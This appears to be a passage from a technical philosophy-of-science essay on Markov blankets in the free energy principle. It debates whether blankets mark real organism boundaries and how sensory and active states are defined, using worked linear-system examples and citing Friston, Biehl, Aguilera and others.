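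On this view, we can no longer use the blanket to determine where an organism ends, or which of its states are really sensory. This is a considerable retreat for some of the theory's supporters, since Ramstead and co-authors had said in 2019 that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems were "ontological". Friston has not made that retreat, and says in his own commentary that the theory does use blankets in an ontological sense, though he allows that there are many ways of carving nature at its joints.

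Kiverstein and Kirchhoff take an intermediate position. They accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy" and argue that a blanket can pick out a real boundary without being one, much as a line on a map can follow a real coast. This distinction also answers the charge of confusing map and territory, while keeping the claim that the boundary exists in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that this kind of realism is possible, but reply that it needs a stable and non-arbitrary way of getting from the model to the system. They say researchers have so far applied the formalism only to toy models that take this for granted.

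The most direct answer to the charge that the labels are arbitrary is *sparse coupling*, the requirement that certain parts of a system do not directly influence certain others. Friston, Da Costa and Parr restrict the principle to blankets "that emerge under sparse flows", and *On Bayesian Mechanics* builds the same assumption into its partition.

Bruineberg and colleagues call sparse coupling an arbitrary assumption, which is fair if it is supposed to hold for every object. But once the variables are listed, whether a particular system is sparsely coupled doesn't depend on the modeller. Someone could test the patient's leg by holding the other variables fixed and tapping the tendon. This reply answers the objection that the labels are arbitrary even after the variables and internal states are chosen, but it doesn't settle how to choose them. It also doesn't answer the objection that the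 theory redescribes everything as inference, because the three weights on springs are sparsely coupled too.

### A blanket does not make a membrane

None of these replies explains why there is a boundary to label. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that a blanket can't explain this. An organism makes and repairs its membrane and replaces the material in it. A blanket is a statistical structure defined relative to a model, so it can redescribe the distinction between the organism and its surroundings but does not produce it. Citing the blanket as the source of the boundary presupposes the organisation that needs explaining.

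They start from *organisational closure*, meaning that an organism takes in matter and energy from outside but produces and maintains the structures that direct its own processes, such as enzymes and receptors. They look for blankets in a model of how the organism's variables depend on each other over time only after identifying the organism in this way. They then check whether each component process receives disturbances through genuine measuring structures, affects the rest of the organism through genuine control structures, and helps to maintain the processes that maintain it. If it meets all three conditions, its blanket describes a real interface.

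These questions sort out the reflex example better than the network did. The patient's body grows and maintains the sensory nerve and the spinal neurons, but not the hammer or the stranger's foot. The three weights on springs also fail the test, since none of them maintains anything. But the information needed to answer the questions comes from physiology and is not in the network, which supports Bruineberg's claim that the conclusions depend on the extra premises. It also means that the labels can go beyond the blanket without being arbitrary.

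It is easy to go from using the blanket to describe an organism to using it to explain the organism. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) says clearly that self-organisation and active maintenance generate an organism's boundaries and that the blanket "formally describes these boundaries". It then says that the blanket and the organism's continuous activity together give the organism a rudimentary self.

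Even a real organism may not divide neatly into sensory and active parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a large single cell that coordinates its behaviour without a nervous system. The same chemical and mechanical processes that register a disturbance also take part in its movement and growth, so sensing and acting are hard to separate. The slime mould maintains its own boundary as well as any cell does, but a modeller who labelled one part of that boundary sensory and another part active might be imposing a distinction that doesn't exist in the organism.

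## Does the system fix which boundary states are sensory?

A slime mould may have no separate sensory part, but if we can write down a system's equations, we can calculate whether it has one. A Markov blanket alone does not determine which of its states are sensory. The equations of motion do, but published definitions of "sensory" and "active" sometimes apply to different states, and even under one definition the answer can depend on which variables we use to describe the system. The calculations below with a loop, a membrane and changes of coordinates are elementary and do not come from a paper.

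### A loop and its reverse

Take one variable for each of the four roles and connect them in a circle. The outside η drives s, s drives the inside μ, μ drives a, and a drives η:

- dη/dt = −η + 0.8a + ω_η
- ds/dt = −s + 0.8η + ω_s
- dμ/dt = −μ + 0.8s + ω_μ
- da/dt = −a + 0.8μ + ω_a

Every variable decays at rate 1 and drives the next with a gain of 0.8. The noises are independent and equally strong, with Γ = 1. In *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles*, Sakthivadivel (2026) draws the same circle for a system with a sensor and an actuator, and describes its boundary as "a pair of directed channels". Here s is sensory and a is active.

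At steady state the four variables are jointly Gaussian, with this precision matrix:

| | η | s | μ | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| s | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| μ | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| a | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |

For any gain g between 0 and 1, the entries between neighbours in the loop are −g/2. (With a gain of 1 or more, the loop never settles.) The entry between η and μ is zero, so s and a form a Markov blanket. The correlation between η and μ is 8/17, or about 0.47, but it is zero once s and a are known.

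If every arrow is reversed, the outside drives a, a drives the inside, the inside drives s, and s drives the outside. The precision matrix and the blanket stay the same, but a is now sensory and s is active. We can also divide each gain equally between the two directions, so that neighbours influence each other with a strength of 0.4 each way. The matrix is again unchanged, but now the inside and the outside each influence both boundary variables.

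| | Loop | Reversed loop | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of η | −η + 0.8a | −η + 0.8s | −η + 0.4s + 0.4a |
| Flow of s | −s + 0.8η | −s + 0.8μ | −s + 0.4η + 0.4μ |
| Flow of μ | −μ + 0.8s | −μ + 0.8a | −μ + 0.4s + 0.4a |
| Flow of a | −a + 0.8μ | −a + 0.8η | −a + 0.4η + 0.4μ |
| Label of s | sensory | active | neither |
| Label of a | active | sensory | neither |

The flow is Mx, where the matrix M holds the decay rates and gains. The steady-state covariance Σ satisfies the Lyapunov equation, MΣ + ΣMᵀ + 2Γ = 0, which balances the spread from noise against the contraction from the flow. In all three systems M commutes with its transpose, and the solution has precision matrix −(M + Mᵀ)/2. Reversing the arrows turns M into Mᵀ, which doesn't change the sum M + Mᵀ, and neither does dividing the gains between the two directions.

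In the first example from Da Costa and colleagues, circulation let the inside and outside act on each other directly. None of these three systems allows that. So even if we know that a blanket exists and that the inside and outside interact only through the boundary, we still can't tell which boundary variable is the sensor.

A blanket is usually drawn as an undirected graph, as Da Costa and colleagues do, with lines instead of arrows and no line between inside and outside. For the loop, this graph is a square with η and μ at opposite corners, and nothing in it distinguishes s from a. In his thesis, Da Costa divides the blanket by referring to organs, with olfactory or visual receptors as sensory states and muscles as active states. That is a sensible way to label an animal's states, but it relies on what we know about receptors and muscles.

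### What else we need to know

A covariance matrix for four variables contains 10 different numbers, six too few to determine the 16 entries of M. This shortfall equals the number of independent entries in Q, the matrix that supplies the solenoidal flow.

*Identifiability in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2022) studies this problem using single snapshots of many independent copies of a linear system. It treats the entries of M as cause-and-effect relations and assumes in advance which of them are zero. This can help us recover the strengths of the arrows only if we already know where the arrows are. The arrows of the loop and those of the reversed loop both fit the data perfectly.

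Even if we assume the directed interface, snapshots still aren't enough to recover the strengths of the influences. *Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs with Reciprocal Interactions* (2026) uses a test for whether snapshots determine M, given the noise and a list of absent influences. For four variables, the test requires a matrix with one row for each absent influence to have six independent rows. With one variable in each role, the flow equations of Friston and colleagues exclude only four influences, so the matrix has only four rows. So even someone who knows which variable is the sensor can't generally work out from snapshots how strongly the outside drives it.

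The steady state also doesn't determine how fast the system runs. If we double both the flow and the covariance of the noise, the system runs twice as fast but has the same steady state. *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore treats M as recoverable from the steady-state covariance only up to an overall scale. This ambiguity doesn't affect the sensory and active labels, because rescaling M doesn't change which influences are present.

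Time order does distinguish the loop from its reverse. At any one moment, the correlation between η and s is 0.59. In the original loop, s has a correlation of 0.60 with the value of η one unit of time earlier, while η has a correlation of only 0.46 with the value of s one unit earlier. In the reversed loop, these two figures are swapped. The reversed loop behaves exactly like the original run backwards in time, so we also have to know the direction of time to tell them apart.

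If we record all four variables and know that the system is linear, the full set of correlations over a short enough interval determines M. A single lagged correlation doesn't prove that η influences s, because an unrecorded common cause might reach η before it reaches s.

Interventions can settle the question without a time series. Suppose we hold s at 1 and leave the other variables alone. In the original loop, the averages settle at 0.8 for μ, 0.64 for a and 0.51 for η. In the reversed loop, the values for μ and η are swapped. The effect weakens along the arrows, so a snapshot taken after the intervention shows which way they point. *One Intervention per Component is Enough* (2026) argues for a more general result of this kind in linear systems. The loop is a single component because every variable in it eventually affects every other.

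We can also test the definition of a sensory state directly by holding η at 1 and μ at 0 and observing s and a. In the original loop, s settles around 0.8 and a around 0. In the reversed loop, a responds to η and s doesn't.

With a real cell, the hard part is knowing that we have intervened on the right variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that a causal model makes predictions about the world only once we have determined which actions correspond to which interventions in the model. For example, an action that counts as setting a medical treatment should change who gets the treatment without changing how patients respond to it. An experimenter who presses on a membrane to stimulate its receptors may also bend the filaments underneath. That would change both the sensory and the active state, so we couldn't tell from the cell's response which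 is which.

The third option is to start from equations that other experiments have already established. The neuron models in *Markov Blankets in the Brain* do this, since physiologists have long studied single neurons by injecting currents and controlling the voltage. Such equations specify every direct influence, and therefore the direction of the loop. We then need a definition that uses these directions to label boundary states as sensory or active.

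### The current that is both sensory and active

Friston's 2013 test depends only on which blanket states are children of external states. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* also describes a classification based on relations to internal states. Under this classification, parents of internal states are sensory, while children of internal states and those children's other parents (*co-parents*) are active. In the loop, both methods classify s as sensory and a as active.

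The two tests classify a co-parent differently when external states drive it, as with the injected current in the paper's own Hodgkin–Huxley example. The current and the ion channels, which are internal, both change the membrane voltage, so the current is a co-parent and therefore active by one test. But the electrophysiologist controls the current, which makes it sensory by the 2013 test, and the paper's table of neuron models also lists it as sensory.

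The voltage is both sensory and active when classified by its links to the internal states. It is their parent because it opens and closes the channels, and their child because the channels change it. Under the 2013 test, however, it is active, because the electrophysiologist affects it only through the current. The same conflicts arise in two simpler neuron models in the table, FitzHugh–Nagumo and Morris–Lecar.

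The paper's flow equations give the same answer as the table for the Hodgkin–Huxley case. The equations are best read as the definition, and the talk of parents and children as an informal explanation borrowed from graphs without loops. In a dynamical system, one variable is often both a parent and a child of another, which such graphs don't allow.

The informal version has nevertheless caused confusion. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) reconstructs Friston's simulated soup by treating the parents of the internal subsystems as sensory and their children as active, and notes that it is not clear which group the co-parents belong to. Friston's 2013 test does classify the co-parents, because it covers the whole blanket. Biehl's version would also give many subsystems both labels, since most influence between neighbours in the soup is mutual.

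In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, sensory states must be affected by external states and not by internal ones, and they must also affect internal states. If "affect" means direct influence, the injected current no longer qualifies as sensory, because it reaches the ion channels only by changing the voltage. If indirect influence counts, the current does affect the channels, but the channels may also affect the current, because the electrophysiologist can adjust it after watching the voltage. The definition works for this example only if indirect influence counts from sensory to internal states but not from internal to sensory states.

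### Counting steps from the inside

Friston and colleagues (2022) define sensory and active states using Markov boundaries rather than parents and children. The *Markov boundary* of a set of variables is the smallest blanket that separates the set from everything else. The active states are the Markov boundary of the internal states, and the sensory states are the Markov boundary of the active and internal states together. All remaining states are external.

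One method uses the second derivatives of the negative logarithm of the steady-state density to separate internal, active, sensory and external states. In a Gaussian system, these derivatives are the entries of the precision matrix. If we draw a line between every pair of variables with a nonzero entry, the active states are one step from the internal states, the sensory states are two steps away, and everything further away is external.

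On a chain that runs from η to s to a to μ, labeling states by their distance from the inside gives the expected labels. But suppose there is only one membrane variable, m, which interacts with both the inside and the outside. Then m is active because it is one step from the inside, and the outside is sensory because it is two steps away, so no external states remain. If the inside is a bacterium and the outside is a pond, the whole pond counts as the bacterium's sensory state.

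If we start from the pond instead, the membrane is again one step away and again active, and the interior of the bacterium is the pond's sensory state. So the membrane is active whichever side we start from, but under the 2013 test it is sensory in both cases.

Adding a variable to the diagram changes the labels again. We can divide the pond into near water and far water, with the near water between the far water and the membrane. If we treat the bacterium as internal, the membrane is active, the near water is sensory and the far water is external. If we treat the far water as internal, the near water is active, the membrane is sensory and the bacterium is external. These labels depend on how finely someone divides the water, though the membrane does the same thing in each case.

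The definition doesn't depend on direction either, because the precision matrix is symmetric. In the loop, its reverse and the version that runs both ways, s and a are both one step from μ, so both are active, and η is sensory.

Friston and colleagues wouldn't apply it to the loop. They derive it for systems in which no influence is absent because two contributions cancel, and they set aside "edge cases, in which some non-zero terms cancel". The loop is such a case. The solenoidal part of the flow contributes −0.4 to the inside's influence on s and the rest of the flow contributes +0.4, so the inside doesn't influence s. The version that runs both ways has no solenoidal flow and no cancellation, so they can't exclude it for the same reason.

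| Basis of the label | s and a in the loop | Single membrane variable | Injected current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence from outside (2013) | sensory and active | sensory | sensory |
| Parents, children and co-parents of the inside | sensory and active | both | active |
| Steps from the inside (2022) | both active, but the loop is excluded | active | depends on the steady-state density |
| Flow equations | sensory and active | neither | sensory |

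The definition based on the flow equations is the best of the four. It accounts for influence from both sides, and it leaves a single shared membrane variable unlabelled rather than putting it in a category that doesn't fit. It also bases the label on direct influence, which an experimenter can test. The disagreement doesn't show that the direction of influence is unreal, but readers have to check which definition of "sensory states" a paper uses.

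Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, similarly complained that some papers define "blanket" by the flow and others by conditional independence. They also describe the four sets as coordinates instead of states, which is helpful because the flow equations depend on a prior choice of coordinate system.

### Adding and subtracting the boundary variables

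Return to the original loop and describe its boundary by two new variables, p = s + a and q = s − a. Their equations are

- dp/dt = −p + 0.8η + 0.8μ + ω_p
- dq/dt = −q + 0.8η − 0.8μ + ω_q

Knowing p and q is the same as knowing s and a, so p and q form a Markov blanket too. Inside and outside still don't directly influence each other, and the noises in p and q are independent, as those in s and a were. But inside and outside now each drive both p and q, so neither variable is sensory or active.

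One objection is that p and q are artificial, and that the original variables, s and a, show what is really going on. We can make part of this objection precise. Switching to p and q hides the split without removing it, because we can recover s and a by adding and subtracting p and q. So we should ask whether a boundary has a split in *some* coordinates, since the answer doesn't depend on which coordinates we start with.

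### When a linear boundary can be split

Suppose a linear system has n blanket variables, collected in a vector b. The external variables η contribute the term B_η η to the flow of b, and the internal variables μ contribute B_μ μ. Each column of B_η is a direction in which one external variable pushes the boundary, and the *column space* of B_η contains every push that the external variables can produce together. The same holds for B_μ and the internal variables.

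Some choice of coordinates splits the boundary into sensory and active states exactly when the two column spaces share only the zero vector. In that case, we can choose sensory coordinates along the directions in which the outside drives the boundary, and active coordinates along those in which the inside drives it. The outside then drives only the sensory coordinates, and the inside only the active ones. If the column spaces share a nonzero vector, both sides can drive the boundary in that direction, and no choice of coordinates can assign it to one side alone.

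For p and q, the outside pushes in the direction (0.8, 0.8) and the inside in the direction (0.8, −0.8). These directions lie on different lines, so a split exists. In the two-way version, the outside and the inside each push s and a in the direction (0.4, 0.4), so no split exists in any coordinates. A single variable that both sides drive also has no split, because both sides push it along the same line.

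The split into sensory and active states is unique, apart from changes of coordinates within each group, when the ranks of the two matrices add up to n. In the loop, each rank is 1 and the boundary has two variables, so s and a are the only possible split, apart from their units. When the ranks add up to less than n, some boundary states could go in either group. For example, a membrane pigment that responds only to other parts of the membrane could be sensory or active. Under the 2013 test, it would count as active by default.

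This result gives some support to the view that the split is a physical fact, because choosing s and a or p and q as the variables doesn't affect whether the boundary has a split, or which combinations of variables make it up. But the test is easy to pass when the boundary has many variables and each side pushes it in only a few directions. Suppose one external and one internal variable both drive two boundary variables, b₁ and b₂, the external one with strengths of 1 and 0.5 and the internal one with strengths of 0.5 and 1. Neither boundary variable looks sensory or active on its own, yet 2b₁ − b₂ responds only to the outside and 2b₂ − b₁ responds only to the inside. Almost any other strengths would also allow a split, because the directions in which the two sides push the boundary would rarely lie along the same line.

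The test is harder to pass when each side can push the boundary in many directions. If the boundary has three variables and each side can push it anywhere in a plane, the two planes share at least a line, so no split exists. A real membrane exchanges many things with both sides, so we could learn something about how it works if we found a split there.

### Correlated noise

The flow equations of Friston and colleagues also require the noise in the sensory states to be independent of the noise in the active states. New coordinates can break this requirement. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.5, suppose the noises in b₁ and b₂ are independent and equally strong. An upward fluctuation in b₁ raises 2b₁ − b₂ and lowers 2b₂ − b₁, while one in b₂ does the reverse, so the noises in the two new variables have a correlation of −0.8. The new variables have the right pattern of influence but don't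 satisfy the full definition.

We can add the requirement to the test. Let N be the covariance of the boundary's noise. A split with independent noises exists exactly when

B_ηᵀ N⁻¹ B_μ = 0

When the boundary variables have independent noises of equal strength, this condition means that every push from the outside is at right angles to every push from the inside. The loop meets it, but the example with strengths of 1 and 0.5 doesn't. With this condition, it is no longer true that almost any large boundary has a split, and the result still doesn't depend on the coordinates we use to describe the boundary.

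Sakthivadivel reaches a closely related condition by a different argument. He considers a boundary that both sides drive and asks how probable its path is, given what the inside and outside do. If the two sides' contributions are at right angles once we allow for the noise, this probability separates into one factor for the outside and another for the inside. The stricter test therefore picks out boundaries where the evidence about one side can be separated from the evidence about the other.

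Both tests apply to linear systems. In a nonlinear system, B_η and B_μ can change with the state, so a boundary might have a split near one state but not near another. For example, a cell's interior might influence a receptor only when the cell is starving.

Independent noise still doesn't single out one list of variables, as p and q show. This is partly because the noise is Gaussian. The sum and difference of two independent variables are independent only if those variables are Gaussian. With any other kind of noise, the noises in p and q would be dependent, and someone who recorded them carefully enough would have a reason to prefer s and a. This evidence is usually unavailable because most of the theory assumes Gaussian noise.

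### Moving part of the boundary into the outside

So far we have mixed only the boundary variables with each other. We can also redescribe the outside. In the loop, replace η by h = η + 0.5a. Once we know s and a, knowing h is the same as knowing η, so s and a still form a blanket between h and μ. But the new external variable changes according to

dh/dt = −h + 0.8a + 0.4μ + ω_h

The inside now influences the outside directly, which violates the flow equations. Similarly, the new bit F changed what an action seemed to cause in Critch's four-bit world.

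The test with B_η and B_μ doesn't help here, because it covers only the boundary. The noise does contain a warning sign, though, because the fluctuations in a now also appear in h, and the noises in a and h have a correlation of about 0.45. Requiring independent noises would rule out h, but not p and q.

### Reasons to prefer some variables

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, studied the same difficulty for causal models in general. One of his examples has two particles, at positions P₁ and P₂, that do not affect each other. He redescribes them by C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an action on one variable in the original description is an action on two in the new one. Conversely, changing C while keeping D fixed requires moving both particles.

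In this example C and D are correlated because each contains some of both positions. Neither causes the other, and no hidden variable causes both. An investigator who started with C and D might waste a lot of time looking for such a cause.

Spirtes sees a reason to prefer the positions in this case. The particles are in different places, so changing C while keeping D fixed would require adjusting both particles at the same instant and in exactly the right proportions, which we have no reliable way to do. But the argument doesn't apply to many variables that scientists care about, such as inflation and economic output, because these don't occupy separate regions of space.

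He also warns that our actions may not always match the variables we consider real. Doctors once measured total cholesterol, which combines a kind that causes heart attacks with a kind that prevents them. But a drug might act on the total and leave the difference between the two kinds unchanged. The sum and difference would then be the better variables for describing its effect.

*Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general, and explores how far possible interventions or a preference for simplicity can help us choose between sets of variables. In the loop, simplicity favors s and a, which give four arrows between different variables, over p and q, which give eight because each boundary variable then influences both sides and is influenced by both.

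For the version that runs both ways, the sum and difference, p and q, give a simpler description than s and a. They reduce the number of arrows from eight to four, because q receives nothing from either side and influences neither. Both sides drive p, and all the interaction passes through it. The simplest description of this system therefore has one undivided boundary variable and a second variable that plays no part in the interaction. So Beck and Ramstead's preference for simple descriptions could count against a split as well as in favour of one.

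Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables we include. Eberhardt quotes the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which x is a direct cause of z *with respect to a set of variables* if some intervention on x would change z while we hold every other variable in the set fixed. If we leave s out of our description of the loop, we have nothing to hold fixed between η and μ, so the outside becomes a direct cause of the inside. The boundary we describe then has no sensory part, even though the system hasn't changed.

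The choice is still not arbitrary for a bacterium, because its receptors and flagellar motors are separate structures. An experimenter can intervene on either one alone, by blocking a receptor or jamming a motor. It would be much harder to change the sum of their activities while keeping the difference fixed. This is a good reason to describe the boundary by s and a rather than by their sum and difference. With the slime mould, an experimenter may be unable to change sensing without changing movement, and then we would not have this reason.

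## Can one-way influence and conditional independence hold together?

Suppose an experimenter blocks a bacterium's receptors, jams its motors, and finds that all four exclusions of the directed interface hold. The receptors are then sensory states and the motors are active states, but together they may still not form a Markov blanket. The exclusions are about which states influence which others, while a Markov blanket in the steady-state sense is about what we can predict from the system's state at a single instant. We can call this kind of blanket a *momentary blanket*.

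Biehl and colleagues proved that a system can have either a directed interface or a momentary blanket without the other. Some systems have both, but researchers still disagree about how special such a system has to be and whether a slightly imperfect blanket is good enough.

### A directed interface that is not a blanket

The counterexample has one variable in each role, with independent noise of equal strength (Γ = 1):

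- dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + ω_η
- ds/dt = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + ω_s
- da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + ω_a
- dμ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + ω_μ

The inside, μ, is missing from the first two equations and the outside, η, is missing from the last two, so s is sensory and a is active. At steady state, the correlation between η and μ is 0.44. Their *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains when s and a are held fixed, is about 0.15. So even if we knew s and a exactly, observing the outside would still improve our guess about the inside.

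The number ⅔ has nothing to do with it. Biehl and colleagues remark that the dependence is generic in the family of systems from which they took the example, which means that only special values avoid it. We can check this by giving all eight influences between different variables a common strength m. The precision-matrix entry for η and μ is then

−m²(m + 2) / (m⁴ + 4)

The system settles down for any m between −1 and 0.5. Within that range, the entry is zero only when m is zero, and then the four variables don't interact. But the departure from conditional independence shrinks quickly as the influences weaken, and at m = −0.1 the partial correlation is about 0.005.

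In the converse example, m = −0.5 and the partial correlation is about 0.10. When Biehl and colleagues add all four forbidden influences, each with a strength of about −0.08, the partial correlation becomes exactly zero. In this system, s and a form a perfect blanket only because the inside and the outside also influence each other directly.

### Where the leftover dependence comes from

A system with three variables shows why one-way influence doesn't guarantee conditional independence. In this system, s fluctuates on its own and drives both the outside and the inside with strength g, and all three variables decay at rate 1. In one of Pearl's graphs, two effects linked only by a common cause are independent once we know the cause's value. Here, the outside and the inside still have a partial correlation of g²/(4 + g²) given the present value of s, which is 0.2 when g is 1. This is because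 both have been responding to earlier values of s, and we can't recover those from its present value.

The flow equations allow a sensory state to influence external states directly, as the skin of your palm does when you push a door. But this influence is one of the easiest ways to lose the Markov blanket, meaning that internal and external states are no longer conditionally independent given the sensory and active states.

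Aguilera and colleagues found the same effect in their weakly coupled linear systems. They set every decay rate to 1, gave every variable the same amount of noise, and expanded the precision matrix in powers of the strengths of influence. Write C_ηs for the strength with which s influences η, and so on. With one variable in each role, the partial correlation between outside and inside is approximately

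¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

The first product is the effect of a sensory state that drives both sides, and the second is the effect of an active state that drives both. When the eight influences are each −0.1, the formula gives 0.005, which agrees with the exact result.

They applied the expansion to three kinds of loop.

| Loop | Influences | Weak influences | Stronger influences |
|---|---|---|---|
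| Canonical | everything the flow equations permit | blanket fails unless the two products cancel | generally fails |
| Circular | η to s to μ to a to η, one way only | holds to second order | generally fails |
| Chain | η, s, a and μ in a row, with equal influence in both directions between neighbours | holds to second order | exact if the influences within each set are symmetric too |

"To second order" means that no term containing a product of two strengths spoils the blanket, though products of more strengths may.

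In the canonical loop, the two products can cancel if the sensory state pushes the outside and the inside in opposite directions while the active state pushes them in the same direction. In one of the other examples from Biehl and colleagues, the sensory state influences the outside at −0.35 and the inside at +0.35, and the active state influences both at −0.35. The resulting blanket is exact, but changing just one of those four influences would generally destroy it.

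The circular loop also needs some tuning to have an exact blanket. If its gains alternate between g and h, the precision-matrix entry is proportional to gh(g² − h²). This entry is zero when the gains are equal, however strong they are, so the loop with four gains of 0.8 that we used to compare sensory and active labels has an exact blanket. If the gains are 0.2 and 0.1, the blanket fails, but the partial correlation is smaller than 0.0001.

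### The demand for symmetry

Aguilera and colleagues conclude that suitable systems lack the asymmetries between perception and action that we expect in living things. This lack of asymmetry comes mainly from a requirement on the solenoidal flow, added to the requirement of a blanket. The blanket alone cannot explain it, because some circular loops have exact blankets, and a circular loop is as asymmetric as a loop can be.

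Circulation *links* two variables if the matrix Q, which supplies the solenoidal flow, has a non-zero entry for that pair. The version of Friston's theory that Aguilera and colleagues examined requires that circulation not link states of different kinds. Otherwise the average flow contains extra terms and no longer simply follows the gradient of the quantity that, according to the theory, is being minimised.

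In a weakly coupled system, the circulation linking the active state to the outside is, to first order, half the strength of the active state's influence on the outside. An equal influence in the opposite direction would cancel this circulation, but in a directed interface the outside can't influence active states. We can therefore remove the circulation only by removing the influence of active states on the outside. For the same reason, we have to remove the influence of sensory states on the inside. Removing both influences leaves the chain in the table.

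Biehl and colleagues had already reached this chain without assuming weak coupling. The flow is −(Γ + Q)Πx, where the precision matrix Π is symmetric. If circulation doesn't link two different kinds of state, the influence in each direction depends on the same entries of Π, so neither kind can influence the other without being influenced in return. Given the four exclusions, sensory states can then influence internal states only through active states, and active states can influence external states only through sensory states.

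(The condition they state would let circulation link sensory and active states. Their proof needs that link to be absent as well, as it was in the paper they were criticising.)

They doubt that s can then be meaningfully interpreted as sensory input and a as influence on the outside. In a strict chain, a signal from the eye would have to pass through the muscles to reach the brain. This is a poor general model of an agent, though it is less absurd for a simple cell. Friston has drawn cells this way, with the active filaments between the sensory membrane and the interior.

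### Letting circulation stay on its own side

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They agree that neither property implies the other, and say that the theory applies only to systems that have both. They also concede that early formulations did not make this explicit and that much of the criticism is therefore understandable. They see the task as finding the form of flow that gives both properties.

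They propose a looser restriction, under which circulation may link external states with sensory states, and active states with internal states, but may not cross between these two pairs. They suggest the eardrum, which oscillates with the vibrating air, as an example of the first link, and the pacemakers in the nervous system that produce breathing and other rhythmic behaviour as an example of the second.

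In linear systems this restriction is enough. Under the directed interface, μ influences neither η nor s. If circulation doesn't cross between the halves, the matrix of μ's influences on η and s is the product of the block of −(Γ + Q) for η and s and the entries of Π that connect η and s to μ. This block is invertible because Γ is positive and Q is antisymmetric, so the product can be zero only if those entries of Π are zero. Therefore η and μ are conditionally independent, as a momentary blanket requires, and so are s and μ.

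Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reached a slightly weaker result. For systems of this form, they reduced the blanket to the condition that the circulation between η and s, multiplied by the entry of Π for s and μ, is zero. This condition always holds when internal states do not influence sensory states.

One-way influence also survives, as the following system shows. Its four noise terms, which the equations leave out, are independent and have Γ = 1:

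- dη/dt = −0.75η + 0.25a
- ds/dt = η − 1.25s + 0.5a
- da/dt = 0.5s − 1.25a + μ
- dμ/dt = 0.25s − 0.75μ

The outside drives the sensor, the sensor drives the inside, the inside drives the actuator, and the actuator drives the outside. None of these influences is returned. The sensor and the actuator also influence each other equally. The precision matrix is

| | η | s | a | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
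| η | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| s | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| a | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| μ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Outside and inside have a correlation of 0.25, which falls to zero when we condition on s and a. The variables have the statistics of a chain even though their influences run in a circle. So a system can have a directed interface and a blanket that holds exactly at each moment while its sensor still influences the inside directly.

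Some similar systems also have an exact blanket. In this one, circulation links η with s, and μ with a, at a strength of 0.5. If we reduce that to 0.4 and keep the same precision matrix, the influences change slightly, so that the sensor also acts on the outside with a strength of 0.1, but the blanket is still exact.

But the two properties hold together only for certain combinations of decay rates and influence strengths. With one variable in each role, the directed interface leaves twelve numbers free (four decay rates and eight influences). The restriction on circulation leaves only nine, so choosing the twelve at random would almost never produce a system with both properties.

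The restriction also limits how strong perception and action can be. The sensor's direct influence on the inside, 0.25, is the strength of the circulation (0.5) multiplied by the size of the entry of Π for s and a (also 0.5). If all the non-zero off-diagonal entries of Π were −0.1 and the circulation were 0.1, the outside would drive the sensor with a strength of 0.2, but the sensor would drive the inside with a strength of only 0.01. This helps to explain why Aguilera and colleagues report similar problems for the looser restriction. In a weakly coupled system, the looser restriction permits direct perception and action but makes them much weaker than the other influences.

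A problem also arises when the blanket is exact but circulation crosses between the halves, as in the example with influences of 0.35. The argument that active and internal states tend towards the particle's most frequent configurations left out circulation. Biehl and colleagues show that the general result has an extra term, which depends on how the probability of a configuration changes with the *sensory* state. The gradient with respect to the active and internal states therefore no longer determines the active state's average motion by itself, even though the boundary satisfies both definitions.

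### Which of the two is the coincidence?

Friston and colleagues later derived conditional independence from absent influences in another way. They assumed that no influence is absent merely because non-zero terms cancel, and set the exceptions aside as edge cases. Under that assumption, and with some restrictions on how circulation varies with the state, an absent influence implies a zero entry in the precision matrix.

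The counterexample with strengths of −⅔ violates this assumption. The influence of the inside on the outside has three terms: +0.141 from the gradient part of the flow, +0.046 from circulation through the sensory state, and −0.187 from circulation through the active state. They sum to zero, so the first equation does not contain μ.

The three terms add up to zero because we left μ out of the first equation. If we change all the strengths from −⅔ to −0.6, the terms change but still add up to zero, while the partial correlation falls only to 0.13. The omission of μ is fixed first, and the steady-state density and the circulation adjust to it.

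So what is typical depends on how we choose the system. If we choose the density and the circulation independently, a cancellation will almost never remove an influence, and the systems that Friston and his collaborators set aside really are edge cases. If we instead choose the influences and leave four of them out, the cancellation happens automatically, and an exact blanket is rare.

The second way is more natural for someone who regards the split as a physical fact about influence. On that view, the equations of motion come first and the density follows from them. The no-cancellation assumption is still a legitimate restriction on which systems the theory describes, but we can't defend it by saying it only excludes coincidences.

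### A blanket that fails by a thousandth

Removing only the influence that the sensor and actuator have on each other from the system with the exact blanket leaves the four variables in a pure circular loop with unequal gains. Outside and inside then have a correlation of 0.17. The blanket is no longer exact, but conditioning on it leaves a partial correlation of only about 0.0012.

The standard error of an estimated small partial correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of independent snapshots. To get an estimate two standard errors from zero, we would need about 170 snapshots for the original counterexample and about 2.6 million for this one, so a biologist would be unlikely to notice that this boundary is imperfect.

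The partial correlation is small partly because of the decay rates in this example. If all four variables decay at rate 1 and the gains stay the same, it is about −0.016, which is still small but more than ten times larger. So a proof that the blanket is not exact is little help in judging whether a particular boundary separates inside from outside well enough to be useful. We have to calculate or measure the remaining dependence to judge that.

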